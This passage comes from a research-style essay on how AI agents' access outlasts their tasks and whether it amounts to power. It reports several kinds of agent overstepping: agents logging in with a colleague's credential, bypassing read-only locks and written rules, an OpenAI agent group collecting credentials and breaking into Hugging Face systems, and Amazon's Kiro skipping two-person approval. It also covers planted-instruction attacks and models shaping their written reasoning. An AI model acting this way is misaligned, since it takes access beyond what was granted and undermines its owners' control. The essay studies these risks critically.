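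These percentages depend on the set-up. Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9 percent for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, while Yang and colleagues had measured 55.9 percent. The five larger models that both teams tested ranked in the same order. The agents were authorized to use all six tools, which makes these experiments closer to the expense agent with its old grants than to PocketOS, where nobody had given the agent the token.

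### Other people's credentials

Lim and Neo tested what agents do with a credential that belongs to someone else. They took 100 coding sessions that developers had recorded with Claude Code and cut each one off partway. The model under test continued the work while a second model played the user and supplied the computer's responses. In one scenario the user asked the agent to upload its changes and open a pull request. GitHub rejected the agent's credential, and a nearby file held a working one that belonged to a named colleague.

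The three models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. In one run, it noted that switching accounts might be risky but switched anyway, opened the pull request and switched back. The simulated user objected that the pull request now appeared under the colleague's name, and asked whether the agent could close it or the user should do so later. The agent logged in as the colleague again to close it.

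The rate is probably somewhat higher among agents that see such a credential, because in several runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. The 1 to 6 percent rate doesn't conflict with Anthropic's figure of under 0.01 percent, because Lim and Neo made a stray credential available in every run, whereas Anthropic counted every response its model gave, and in most of those no stray credential would have been available.

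The same models treated a locked file very differently. When an error told them a file they were trying to edit was read-only, they unlocked it or got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. A file lock can look like a fault in the set-up, whereas a colleague's login is under that person's name. Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a written project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock completely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still did so in 13 runs.

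*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect from stating limits. Its benchmark has 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, in which the agent can do damage by going further than the user asked. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt said what the agent was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs when the researchers deleted only that passage. However, users can't set limits on access they have forgotten, such as an old token.

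The software around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in one agent product and 27.7 percent in another. In OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, every model overstepped in between 0.2 and 4.5 percent of runs. In three products that let the agent proceed by default, the rate ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 percent.

Agents can also mishandle old credentials without logging in with them. In the folder-tidying example from Qu and colleagues, three of the four products deleted a backup file holding the only copy of the production credentials. In an example from *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, all four agent-model combinations leaked production credentials when asked to do a routine data migration.

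### Why they do it

Agents might use leftover access because it lets them finish the task, or because they think they're allowed to. Training may have rewarded them for pushing past obstacles. They might also value access for its own sake.

Of the possible motives for using excess access, finishing the task has the strongest evidence. If that is the motive, agents should mostly leave excess access alone until the ordinary route fails, and Parkinson and colleagues found this pattern. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1 percent of tasks without errors and 70.4 percent with them, while Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 6.1 to 87.7 percent. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with 12.9 percent in both conditions. The researchers didn't run the larger models without errors, but those models picked a powerful tool on the first call, before anything had gone wrong, in only 0.2 to 3.3 percent of tasks.

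The incidents fit this pattern too. The PocketOS agent had hit a credential mismatch, and Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't logged in to GitHub when it took another person's token. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's workarounds served the user's task and not any independent goal, though a developer's judgment of its own model deserves some caution. Convenience also plays a part. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of excess privilege, describes a model that preferred tools with fewer required inputs.

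Some of this behaviour happens because agents misread what they are permitted to do. *FORTIS* also describes a model that treated a missing feature in a narrow tool as authorisation to use a broader one. The locked-file experiment supports this explanation, because two of the three models stopped once someone had written the rule down. However, it doesn't prove that they had misunderstood, since an agent that already suspected the lock was deliberate might also carry on until somebody explicitly forbade it.

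In other cases the agent had the information and went ahead anyway. In one of its 13 runs, Kimi K3 called the rule a hard constraint in its written reasoning, then looked for a way around it. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit, and that analysis of the model's internal workings indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. In July, one of OpenAI's agents reasoned that its actions were arguably unauthorised, and weighed that against reaching the goal.

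The drive to finish may itself come from training that rewards persistence. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July events. It found that the model probed the limits of its environment more often as training went on, and that training had reinforced this. Many of the test tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in that evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed, and it didn't train a comparison model without it. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot also suspects that training on long tasks made Kimi K3 too ready to act on its own. Both are developers' hypotheses about their own models, not controlled results.

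The best evidence that AI agents seek access for its own sake also comes from OpenAI. Some of its agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access that might be useful to a group of agents that had formed without permission. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI describes the access as useful to the group, so it still served a purpose, though one only loosely connected to any single agent's task. An employee of Hugging Face, whose systems the agents broke into, told Fortune (2026) that the agent wasn't trying to break things and was mapping out what it could do. That description would fit an agent surveying its options for a task, but also one seeking access for its own sake.

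Behaviour alone can be misleading about an agent's motives. Many of OpenAI's agents kept trying to get further into Hugging Face's systems days after they had the right answer to their test. According to their written reasoning, they did so because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found the answer. Without that reasoning, OpenAI could not have told this motive apart from wanting access for its own sake. Written reasoning may become less dependable as evidence, since Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

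Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, and found no evidence of hidden goals. The model's scores for inappropriate self-preservation matched those of Claude Opus 4.5 within the margin of error. Anthropic cautions that tests on this scale are bound to miss very rare failures.

The experiments can't settle the question either, because the extra access always helped with the task. An agent could complete the job with any of the powerful tools in the tests by Yang and colleagues, or with the colleague's credential in Lim and Neo's. It would therefore have reason to use that access whether it was pursuing only the task or also seeking access for its own sake. To separate the two, researchers would have to leave a working credential where it is no help with the task, or let the agent finish and then see whether it keeps a copy. The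 benchmark by Qu and colleagues includes a scenario type about hoarding credentials during a deployment, but its headline rates combine those runs with ones involving deletions and unrequested edits.

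## What passes from one task to the next?

The instance of the expense agent that filed Monday's claims stopped running a few minutes later. If an expense agent opens the same mailbox on Thursday, it is a new instance and may have no record of Monday's work. Something other than the running program must have kept the access, though people would still say that "the agent" kept it.

### Four things that can continue

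Four things can outlast an instance: the model, the agent's configuration, its identity in the directory and its credential.

The model is a set of trained numbers, called weights. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights count as the same model, even if they behave differently. Thousands of companies may be running that model. The mail service has no record of the model and has granted it no access, so it can't open this company's mailbox when it runs for someone else.

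The configuration is what the company puts around the model, including instructions, a list of tools and any notes the agent saves between tasks. It affects what access the next instance finds, because the model picks from the tools on that list. But the configuration doesn't grant access by itself. If someone copies the instructions and tool list to another computer without the key, the copy can't open the mailbox.

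Access is tied to the identity and the credential, because the mail service checks those. On Thursday the application uses the stored refresh token and offers the model a tool called "search the mailbox". The new instance can use the tool without knowing who approved the access, when, or for which claims.

Some designers want access to carry over in this way. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) separates an agent's identity from its instances so that the agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) discusses whether an agent has "migrated" or "died" when its owner replaces the model, and bases the agent's continuity on its identity, memory and code. Keeping access makes sense when a server crashes halfway through a long task. But a restart preserves access whether or not the task is finished, so access the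 agent no longer needs carries over too.

### Five cases

Who can use the access depends on which of these things continued.

| Case | Who can act | Who would know | What a revocation reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable model behind the same account | Every new instance, now running the new model | Whoever changed the setting | The account, whichever model is using it |
| The same model under a new account | The new account once it has permissions, and any program that can still use the old one | The administrator who has to grant the permissions again | One account at a time |
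| A key in a shared file | Any agent or person able to read the file | Often nobody, because the service records only the key's account | Every copy of the key, but only if someone revokes the key itself |
| A sub-agent whose parent has ended | The sub-agent, while its token works | The token's issuer, if it keeps track | Perhaps only the parent's access |
| An account whose agent somebody switched off | Anyone who can still get a credential for it, unless the account is disabled too | Whoever reviews the directory and asks what the account is for | The account and all its permissions |

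The first case is easy to create in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, where an agent's definition includes its instructions, tools and model settings. Microsoft says every update produces a new version under the same name. According to its *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience*, the directory identity belongs to the agent as a whole, not to a version. This implies that the identity survives a change of model, though Microsoft doesn't say so outright. If the company switched models, the accounting system would keep receiving requests from the same identity with the same permissions.

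Replacing an agent's model may change its behavior even if the company changes nothing else. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with the same persona, the same written memories of resisting pressure and the same rules. Most of the workplace scenarios in the test pressed the model to break a rule. At the end, Gemma 4 chose a permitted option in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.5 percent and GLM-5.3 Flash in 93.8 percent. Restarting the same model or swapping GLM for DeepSeek changed the rate by less than one point, but Gemma differed from the other two by 2.5 and 3.3 points. All three had promised strong compliance in every run before the scenarios, so asking the new model whether it would follow the rules would not have revealed these differences.

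These are small differences on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also compared models from different developers, not a model with its own successor. The more relevant result here is that the configuration's persona and memories raised Gemma's rate by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. A company that relies on written instructions to keep an agent away from old access can't assume the same instructions will work on the next model.

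The owner could also swap the model on purpose. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that under existing proposals for registering agents, someone could earn a good reputation under one identity and then secretly switch that identity to a malicious model.

An agent that moves to a new account loses its access until someone grants it again, even if the model stays the same. Under Foundry's older arrangement, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and publishing an agent gives it its own. Microsoft warns that the shared identity's roles don't carry over. New agents now get their own identity from the start, but a company that wants one for an older agent has to create a new agent from the same definition and assign its roles again. Microsoft advises removing unnecessary permissions at that point, so the move prompts a review that changing the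 model does not.

But the move doesn't remove the old account's access. The shared identity lasts as long as the project, so a role that an administrator gave it for the expense agent remains available to every other agent that still uses it. An agent that a company published under the old arrangement can also run alongside its replacement until someone deletes it, and because the two have separate identities, the company then has two sets of access for one agent.

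A key in a shared file keeps working even if the agent's model, configuration and identity all change. PocketOS lost its database to an agent that found a token like this. If the invoice agent uses the expense agent's key, an investigator reading the mail system's log will probably investigate the wrong agent. Deleting the expense agent's directory identity won't end the access if the key belongs to another account.

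According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 percent treat agents as independent identities. One reason may be habit, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most organisations handle agents as they handle service accounts.

Sub-agents can keep running without supervision after the agent supervising them ends, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. They recommend that an order to stop pass down to the sub-agents. Such an order may still miss some of them. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a company revokes an agent's access while one of its descendants is offline, and a later descendant then presents a stored grant.

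Copying an agent can also multiply its access. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units. If it creates two successors that each inherit the full limit, together they can spend 200 without either breaking a rule. Restoring an older version of an agent raises a similar problem, since that version may match an authorisation the company has already withdrawn.

Zhu and Wang propose a central ledger that divides the remaining allowance among the copies. When an ancestor loses its access, the ledger blocks each descendant at its next checked action. A restored version would count as a new agent and would not get its old access back. Two separate implementations of their prototype gave the right answer in all 32 decisions they prepared. Their proofs assume that every action passes through the checkpoint, but an agent using a key from a shared file could bypass it.

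"Switching off" an agent can mean stopping the program or disabling its account. If the company only stops the program, the account, like the one behind the retired nightly report, still works for anyone who can get a credential. If an administrator disables the account, it can't sign in, but Microsoft leaves everything else in place. If somebody re-enabled it a year later, its old permissions would presumably work again.

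Deletion takes longer than it appears to. Microsoft keeps a deleted agent blueprint for 30 days in case an administrator wants it back. A background task deletes the identities made from the blueprint, but may do so hours or days later. Microsoft says the task also deletes any user accounts that went with those identities, but elsewhere tells administrators to remove those accounts by hand, so an administrator would be wise to check that they are gone.

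### Approval after a change of model

Whoever approved the expense agent's access judged what the permission covered and how the agent was likely to use it. After the company upgrades the model, the permission still covers the same messages, but the judgement about the agent is out of date.

Suppose the agent has permission to read the whole mailbox, and its original model could barely match receipts to claims. A stronger successor might be able to search ten years of messages, find passwords that colleagues sent each other and work out which systems they open, without any new permissions. If the company runs 40 agents on one default model, changing one setting replaces the model behind all 40, and the new model also gets any leftover permissions those agents hold. A list of the agents' permissions would be the same before and after the change.

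This is an inference from how accounts work, not a report of an incident. But Kang and colleagues describe model upgrades, retirements and cost-saving swaps as routine in working systems. A grant that lasts for several years will probably serve several models, and the person who approved it considered only the first.

The new model may also be more careful than the one it replaces, so a company that reviewed its agents' access might reasonably leave that access unchanged or even widen it. Without a review, the company hasn't decided what access the new model should have.

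Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, would tie each agent's credentials to its model and its full set of tools. A change to either would invalidate the credentials until a person or organisation authorised the agent again. To detect changes in tools, Zhou's system stores a fingerprint of the approved set in the agent's certificate and refuses access when the current set doesn't match. A change of model is harder to detect, because the certificate can name one model while the agent runs another. Zhou suggests using special hardware to prove which model is running, or replaying recorded requests and comparing the answers. Replaying works better for some models than for others, because the nine that Zhou tested differed almost sixfold in how consistently they repeated their answers.

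*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) is about the terms one agent accepts before using another's service. After an agent accepts them, a different model may start running under the same name, so "the reasoning entity that consented may not be the reasoning entity that acts". Kadaboina's protocol therefore records a fingerprint of the model, tools and instructions, and requires fresh consent when the fingerprint changes. This is weaker than Zhou's rule because the new model gives the consent, so no person has to reconsider the access. The agent also reports its own fingerprint, and the service can't check it.

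Having a person re-approve agents might not add much either. Kadaboina built a system that made a company's users accept each new version of its terms, and half of them spent less than four seconds on the screen. An administrator who has to re-approve 40 agents on the day of an upgrade may be no more thorough. But model changes are much rarer than the permission prompts that wear out users of coding agents, so a company could spend longer on each change.

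In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes adjusting how much an agent may do rather than giving it a yes-or-no approval. An agent that had changed significantly wouldn't keep its authority just because its account was the same. It might have to work within lower limits or get a person's approval for each action until there was evidence about the changed system. Good evidence could restore its authority up to a ceiling set by the owner. The method also covers changes in an agent's surroundings. For example, a trading agent tested in calm markets could lose its right to trade alone during a crash. Shajari has tested the method only on simulated trading.

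A company waiting for such systems can review an agent's account whenever its model changes. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval when an agent's tools or ability to delegate to sub-agents changes, and the case for adding model changes is at least as strong.

### Whose access is it?

A company could object that an agent has no access of its own, because the company opened the account, approved the grant and will have to answer for whatever happens. Otsuka and colleagues note that an AI agent has no legal personhood and that its identity is delegated from a person or organisation. Microsoft requires each agent to have at least one sponsor to answer for it. On this view, "the agent's access" is a loose way of describing the company's access, like "the printer's access to the network". The way access passes between tasks seems to support the objection, because the instance ends and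 the model has no rights, so there is no lasting agent to hold the access.

The objection is right about responsibility. If the expense agent emails the payroll to a stranger, the company can't excuse itself by saying the access belonged to the agent. But the mail service accepts any program that can present the credential, whoever is responsible for it. Surapani and colleagues point out that one action may involve four parties: the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. The company may own the access throughout without choosing how any of it is used.

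For the printer or the nightly report, the difference hardly matters, because a person decided in advance what the program would do. Companies do let employees decide what to do, often with more access than their work requires. Shajari argues that this is tolerable because professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing a job restrain people from misusing their access. Some of those restraints can become rules for software, such as requiring a second approval for large payments, but the prospect of losing a job doesn't restrain an agent.

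Ownership determines who must answer for the access and who may revoke it, but it is a poor guide to how the access will be used. Predicting that use requires knowing which programs can present the credential and which model is making their choices. The company still owns the mailbox grant after it upgrades the model or someone pastes the key into a shared file. Either change may completely alter what can be done with the grant, yet the mail service's list of permissions would look the same.

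## Does accumulated access amount to power?

Whether many grants like the expense agent's add up to power for AI agents depends partly on what "power" means.

### What counts as power

A common view in philosophy treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned that view into a formula. They picture an agent that moves step by step through a set of situations, and a goal that gives each situation a score:

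POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

s is the agent's current situation, R(s) is its score under one goal, and V(s, γ) is the highest total score the agent could collect from there on. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. E is the average over many possible goals. The formula leaves out the score of the starting situation because the agent can't control it, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as the scores.

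Suppose each score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can only stay where it is has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two situations has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Ten choices give 10/11 and eleven give 11/12, so each further choice adds less. In this sense, a permission that lets an isolated agent send its first email adds far more power than one that connects an agent that already uses ten services to an eleventh.

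By this definition, leftover access almost automatically counts as power, because Monday's grant lets the expense agent bring about outcomes on Thursday that it otherwise couldn't. An ordinary payroll program has power in the same sense. The formula doesn't measure danger, since it counts every goal equally, whether or not the goal is harmless.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines power more loosely, as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that seek power, meaning they actively try to gain or keep it in ways their designers didn't intend. A system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly cuts off one town during storms may do serious harm. But if it doesn't seek power, it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in.

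Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also become disempowered "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems, as companies and governments hand over more and more of their work and decisions to them. They define disempowerment as losing the ability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

### The argument

The case that leftover access gives AI agents a durable base of power has six premises:

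1. Agents' access outlasts the tasks that people granted it for.
2. Later agents can use that access.
3. The access widens over time.
4. Agents sometimes use access that their current task doesn't call for.
5. Those uses push in similar directions, so they add up instead of cancelling out.
6. Access becomes harder to remove as a company's work comes to depend on it.

If all of these conditions hold, a company's agents gain a lasting ability to change things, even though nobody decided to give it to them, and people find it increasingly hard to take away.

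The best-supported claim is that access outlasts the task it was granted for. Nearly two thirds of the working secrets that developers leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026, although most were static keys, not permissions granted to agents. Research on agents has rarely addressed the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them when circumstances change or let them expire over time.

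Later agents can use the access too, as when Thursday's instance of the expense agent uses Monday's refresh token. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that an agent may also have gained tools, skills and stored experience since a person approved its grant. But probably only a small share of a company's agents can use any given credential.

The evidence that access widens is more mixed, because it depends heavily on the product. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after coding agents had completed 64 ordinary tasks, their stored approvals allowed between 11 and 100 percent of the actions that had once needed a person's consent to run without it. The models did not, however, attempt harmful actions more often.

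Much of the excess access is there from the first day. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two tools that can only read that repository. If the user connects it with an older type of token that covers all repositories, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. When access is too broad from the start, the argument requires only that it outlast the task, not that it widen over time.

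### How permissions combine

An agent that answers support questions needs to read customer records, and an agent that confirms deliveries needs to send mail outside the company. Each permission is harmless for its own task, but an agent with both can email customer records to a stranger. If one administrator gives an agent the first permission for a job in March and another gives it the second for a job in June, each decision may be sensible, but nobody has decided that the agent should have both.

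An agent can make a series of calls that are each authorised but whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this "semantic privilege escalation". An attacker can cause it without a software flaw, and an access system that checks calls one at a time can't detect it. In a simple case from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a purchasing agent makes three $90 purchases of office supplies in one day. Each purchase is within the rules, but together they break the company's daily limit, and no part of the system adds them up.

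The number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Few of these pairs matter. Suppose four of the twenty permissions let an agent read private data and two let it send information outside the company. Only 4 × 2 = 8 pairs could cause a leak. Granting a third way to send information out would add four more dangerous pairs, but the administrator would see only one new item on the list.

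Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa discuss the "lethal trifecta", a dangerous combination of private data, content from untrusted sources and a way to communicate externally. The expense agent's mailbox already contains colleagues' private messages and mail from strangers, so permission to send mail to any address would give the agent all three.

An agent doesn't need permission to read data and permission to send it at the same time because, as Parkinson and colleagues note, it can keep information after losing the access it used to read it. If the agent saves customers' names in its notes in March, it can still send them to someone in June, after an administrator has removed its access to the records.

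Permissions to read data can also be dangerous in combination when an agent draws conclusions from several sources. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem in database security, where attackers worked out protected facts by combining the answers to queries that each looked safe. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites research in which agents linked anonymised interviews to specific people through web searches they were allowed to make. It also cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking parts and succeeded 71 percent of the time across 14 business scenarios. The problem has no general solution, according to the paper.

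These results show that harmful combinations of permissions work when somebody arranges them, but not how often leftover permissions complete one by chance. For most agents, which have only a handful of permissions each, this may seldom happen.

### Access that nobody uses

A sceptic could say that unused access has no effect. Most permissions go unused, in people's accounts as well as software's. Turner and colleagues' definition of power counts an ability whether or not anyone uses it, but that doesn't answer the objection for a company that cares about what actually happens.

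A better answer depends on which unused access the sceptic means. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes granted authority from authority that an agent can reach at a given step and authority that it exercises. The retired nightly report's account still has its grant, but no running program can reach it, so nobody can use it until someone finds the password. The expense agent's old mailbox connection is still on its list of tools, so the agent can reach it in every task.

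In another *CreepScope* test, researchers planted an instruction to send a message using a permission left over from an earlier step. The message went out in all 9 runs where permissions persisted and in none of the 3 runs where each permission expired with its step. The samples are very small, but the mechanism is simple enough to make the result believable.

In that experiment, the agent was following a planted instruction, so the leftover access gave more power to an attacker than to the agent. A company would care about the damage either way. But showing that AI agents themselves are gaining power would require cases where the agent made the choice.

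AI agents have used access in ways people did not intend, though the documented cases don't give a reliable rate. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly documented failures. In 261 of them, an AI system went beyond what its user thought they had delegated in the current task. In 44, authority that people had granted for one purpose spread to other activities, and 28 of these involved agents working largely on their own. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which was supposed to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

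Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover only failures that became public and so do not measure how common such failures are. The collection also includes chatbots and voice assistants, and one incident can fall into several categories. In other sources, measured rates of related behaviour range from under 0.01 percent in Anthropic's monitoring to 6 percent in tests involving a colleague's credential.

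Carlsmith's electrical grid example suggests another reason to care about idle access, one that holds even if no agent ever seeks power. If the power a system already has limits the harm it can do by mistake, leftover access raises that limit. A confused agent can do more damage if it can reach last year's production systems as well as a test database.

### Agents that share no goal

Monday's instance of the expense agent is trying to file claims, and an instance of another agent is trying to fix a build. Such instances share no plan, and most never communicate. Carlsmith notes that a system may plan towards an objective when given a task without having any other, ongoing objectives. It is therefore unclear why these instances' separate uses of spare access would combine into power.

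One reply is that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with different goals would still seek it. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, keeping options open is the best strategy for most goals. But the proof covers only agents that always choose perfectly, and the researchers make no claim about when real systems might behave this way.

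Even for a perfect agent, gaining more power is not always the best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) constructs an environment where one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the move to less power is best for two thirds of possible goals, because the extra options are a detour for most of them. An expense agent that stopped to collect database permissions would be taking a similar detour.

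Philosophers have also questioned whether agents will pursue power just because it is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an agent may not pursue power even if it would help achieve many of the agent's goals, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that most goals favour power, but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its ultimate goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, which an expense agent does not have.

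A more practical reply is that agents built on the same model share its tendencies, even if they have no common goal. If a company runs 40 agents on a model that tends to use a broader tool whenever a narrow one fails, all 40 will tend to do so.

Agents can also influence one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes an experiment in which every agent in a population ran on the same model and supported one of two opposing opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought and asked for its opinion again. On one question, populations that began evenly split consistently moved to the same side. However, agents that work separately on expenses and software aren't told about each other's choices.

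Agents that do communicate won't necessarily cooperate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews research on groups of agents whose models had learned to follow Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These groups met business goals better than single agents did but performed worse on ethical criteria. In other research it reviews, agents that could talk privately sometimes pursued conflicting goals and did worse as a group.

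The argument is weakest here because shared habits may lead agents to collect access in similar ways, but not to use it for a common end. If 40 agents on 40 unrelated jobs each take a broader tool, the company is left with more scattered access, but the agents are no closer to a joint outcome. The main known exception is the group of OpenAI agents that collected credentials for common use in July 2026.

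### How slight tendencies add up

Access can build up even if agents share no common goal. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, and in 0.1 percent of them, or 100 tasks, an agent uses access that nobody assigned for the task. If the agent also leaves behind a new lasting credential in 10 of those, such as a key it created to get around an error, the company gains 10 credentials a month. If they last 36 months on average, the total levels off at 10 × 36 = 360, by the same formula as for the credentials that people create. There would be about 100 after one year and 290 after five.

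Probably nobody would notice the tendency behind this. A manager who checked 1,000 random tasks would expect to find one that used unassigned access, and would have only about a 10% chance of finding a task that left a credential behind.

All these numbers are invented, so it matters how the total changes with them:

| Change to the example | Credentials once the total levels off |
|---|---|
| No change | 360 |
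| Agents use unassigned access in 0.01% of tasks | 36 |
| Agents use unassigned access in 1% of tasks | 3,600 |
| Only 1 in 100 of those uses leaves a credential | 36 |
| Credentials last 2 months on average | 20 |
| Nobody ever removes a credential | No limit, with 10 more every month |

The four starting numbers are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the result in proportion. The result is large mainly because of the average life, which turns ten credentials a month, a number hardly anyone would notice, into several hundred. The average life is also the easiest number for a company to change without giving its agents less work. There is no good evidence for the one-in-ten share, because the published studies count how often agents use other access but not how often they leave something lasting behind.

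People at the slow company in the earlier example left it with 7,200 credentials that last just as long, so the agents' 360 add only 5 percent. Even on these assumptions, forgetful people cause far more of the problem than agents that misbehave. The agents' credentials might be harder to find, though, because no person approved them and they may not be on any list.

The example also assumes that stray credentials don't lead to more of them, but they might, because an agent that finds a working key can use it to create another. If each credential leads to an average of R others during its life, the total levels off at 360/(1 − R), which is 720 if R is 0.5 and 3,600 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the total keeps growing, just as an infection keeps spreading when each patient infects at least one other person.

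Growth of that kind would be a much stronger sign of a base of power than a few hundred forgotten keys, but the example gives no reason to expect it. Even if all ten new credentials a month came from agents that had found one of the 7,200 existing ones, each credential would lead to about 0.05 others over 36 months, a twentieth of what runaway growth requires. There seems to be no published estimate of R for real agents.

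Even the 360 credentials would add almost no power if they opened only unrelated test systems that no agent will visit again.

### Revoking everything at once

An owner who fears any of this can revoke all the agents' access at once. Salesloft and Salesforce did this with Drift's tokens in August 2025, and the thefts from Salesforce stopped. An agent that depends on its owner's systems for all its access has no obvious way to prevent its owner from revoking it.

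The usual reply is that the owner won't want to revoke the agents' access because too much work depends on them. Carlsmith lists increasing people's reliance on an AI system among the ways it might seek power, but reliance can grow without the system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to delegate more authority to AI systems, and those that keep strict human oversight to fall behind. Wang and colleagues add that people who depend on an agent may lose some of their own skill at the task, which would make the task harder to take back.

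These are plausible forecasts more than observed trends. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. No one has shown that companies with more agents take longer to revoke an agent's access.

A company also can't come to depend on leftover access, because that access supports no current work. If the slow company revoked all of its 7,200 credentials, it would miss only the 400 or so that it still needs. The rest survive because the owner can't tell which 400 to keep. If the company later gives its agents ten times as much work, revoking everything will disrupt ten times as much, and that gives the last premise some support.

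Revoking all access also requires knowing which credentials exist. Cloudflare missed four credentials out of thousands in 2023, and intruders used them. Credentials that agents created for themselves would be even easier to miss.

The owner also has to revoke any credential the agent could use to regain access. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can always move between two situations in one step in either direction, its power in them differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible scores and γ is the discount factor. With scores between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that has lost its access token but still has a working refresh token is in nearly this position, so revoking only the access token hardly reduces what the agent can bring about.

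So the objection succeeds against any claim that agents' access is out of their owner's control, because an owner with a complete list of that access can end it.

### Decades of excess permissions

People and ordinary programs have had far more access than they needed for decades, and nobody has seized control of a company through old file permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, in which identities across several cloud platforms used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. If excess access led to power on its own, signs of it should have appeared by now.

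Agents differ from employees in ways that weaken the comparison. Employees leave most of their spare permissions alone partly because they don't know they have them, whereas an agent's software gives the model a list of its tools every time it runs. Earlier schemes that gave staff a limited budget for risky access also relied on their fear of an audit, and agents have no such fear, as Parkinson and colleagues point out.

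Agents that run on the same model are also less independent of one another than employees are. Forty employees would have to agree to misuse their spare permissions in the same way on the same day, but a change of model can alter 40 agents at once, for better or worse. Many small pieces of access could therefore matter in combination, which has few precedents among staff.

The objection still largely holds. Access limits what a person or program could do, but seizing control also takes someone who wants to use many pieces of access for one purpose and can coordinate them. Thieves and spies, including the intruders at Cloudflare and Microsoft, have done this with other people's credentials. Among AI agents, the clearest known example is still OpenAI's test runs of July 2026, in which the agents collected new access rather than relying only on what earlier tasks had left them.

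## How is leftover access found and removed?

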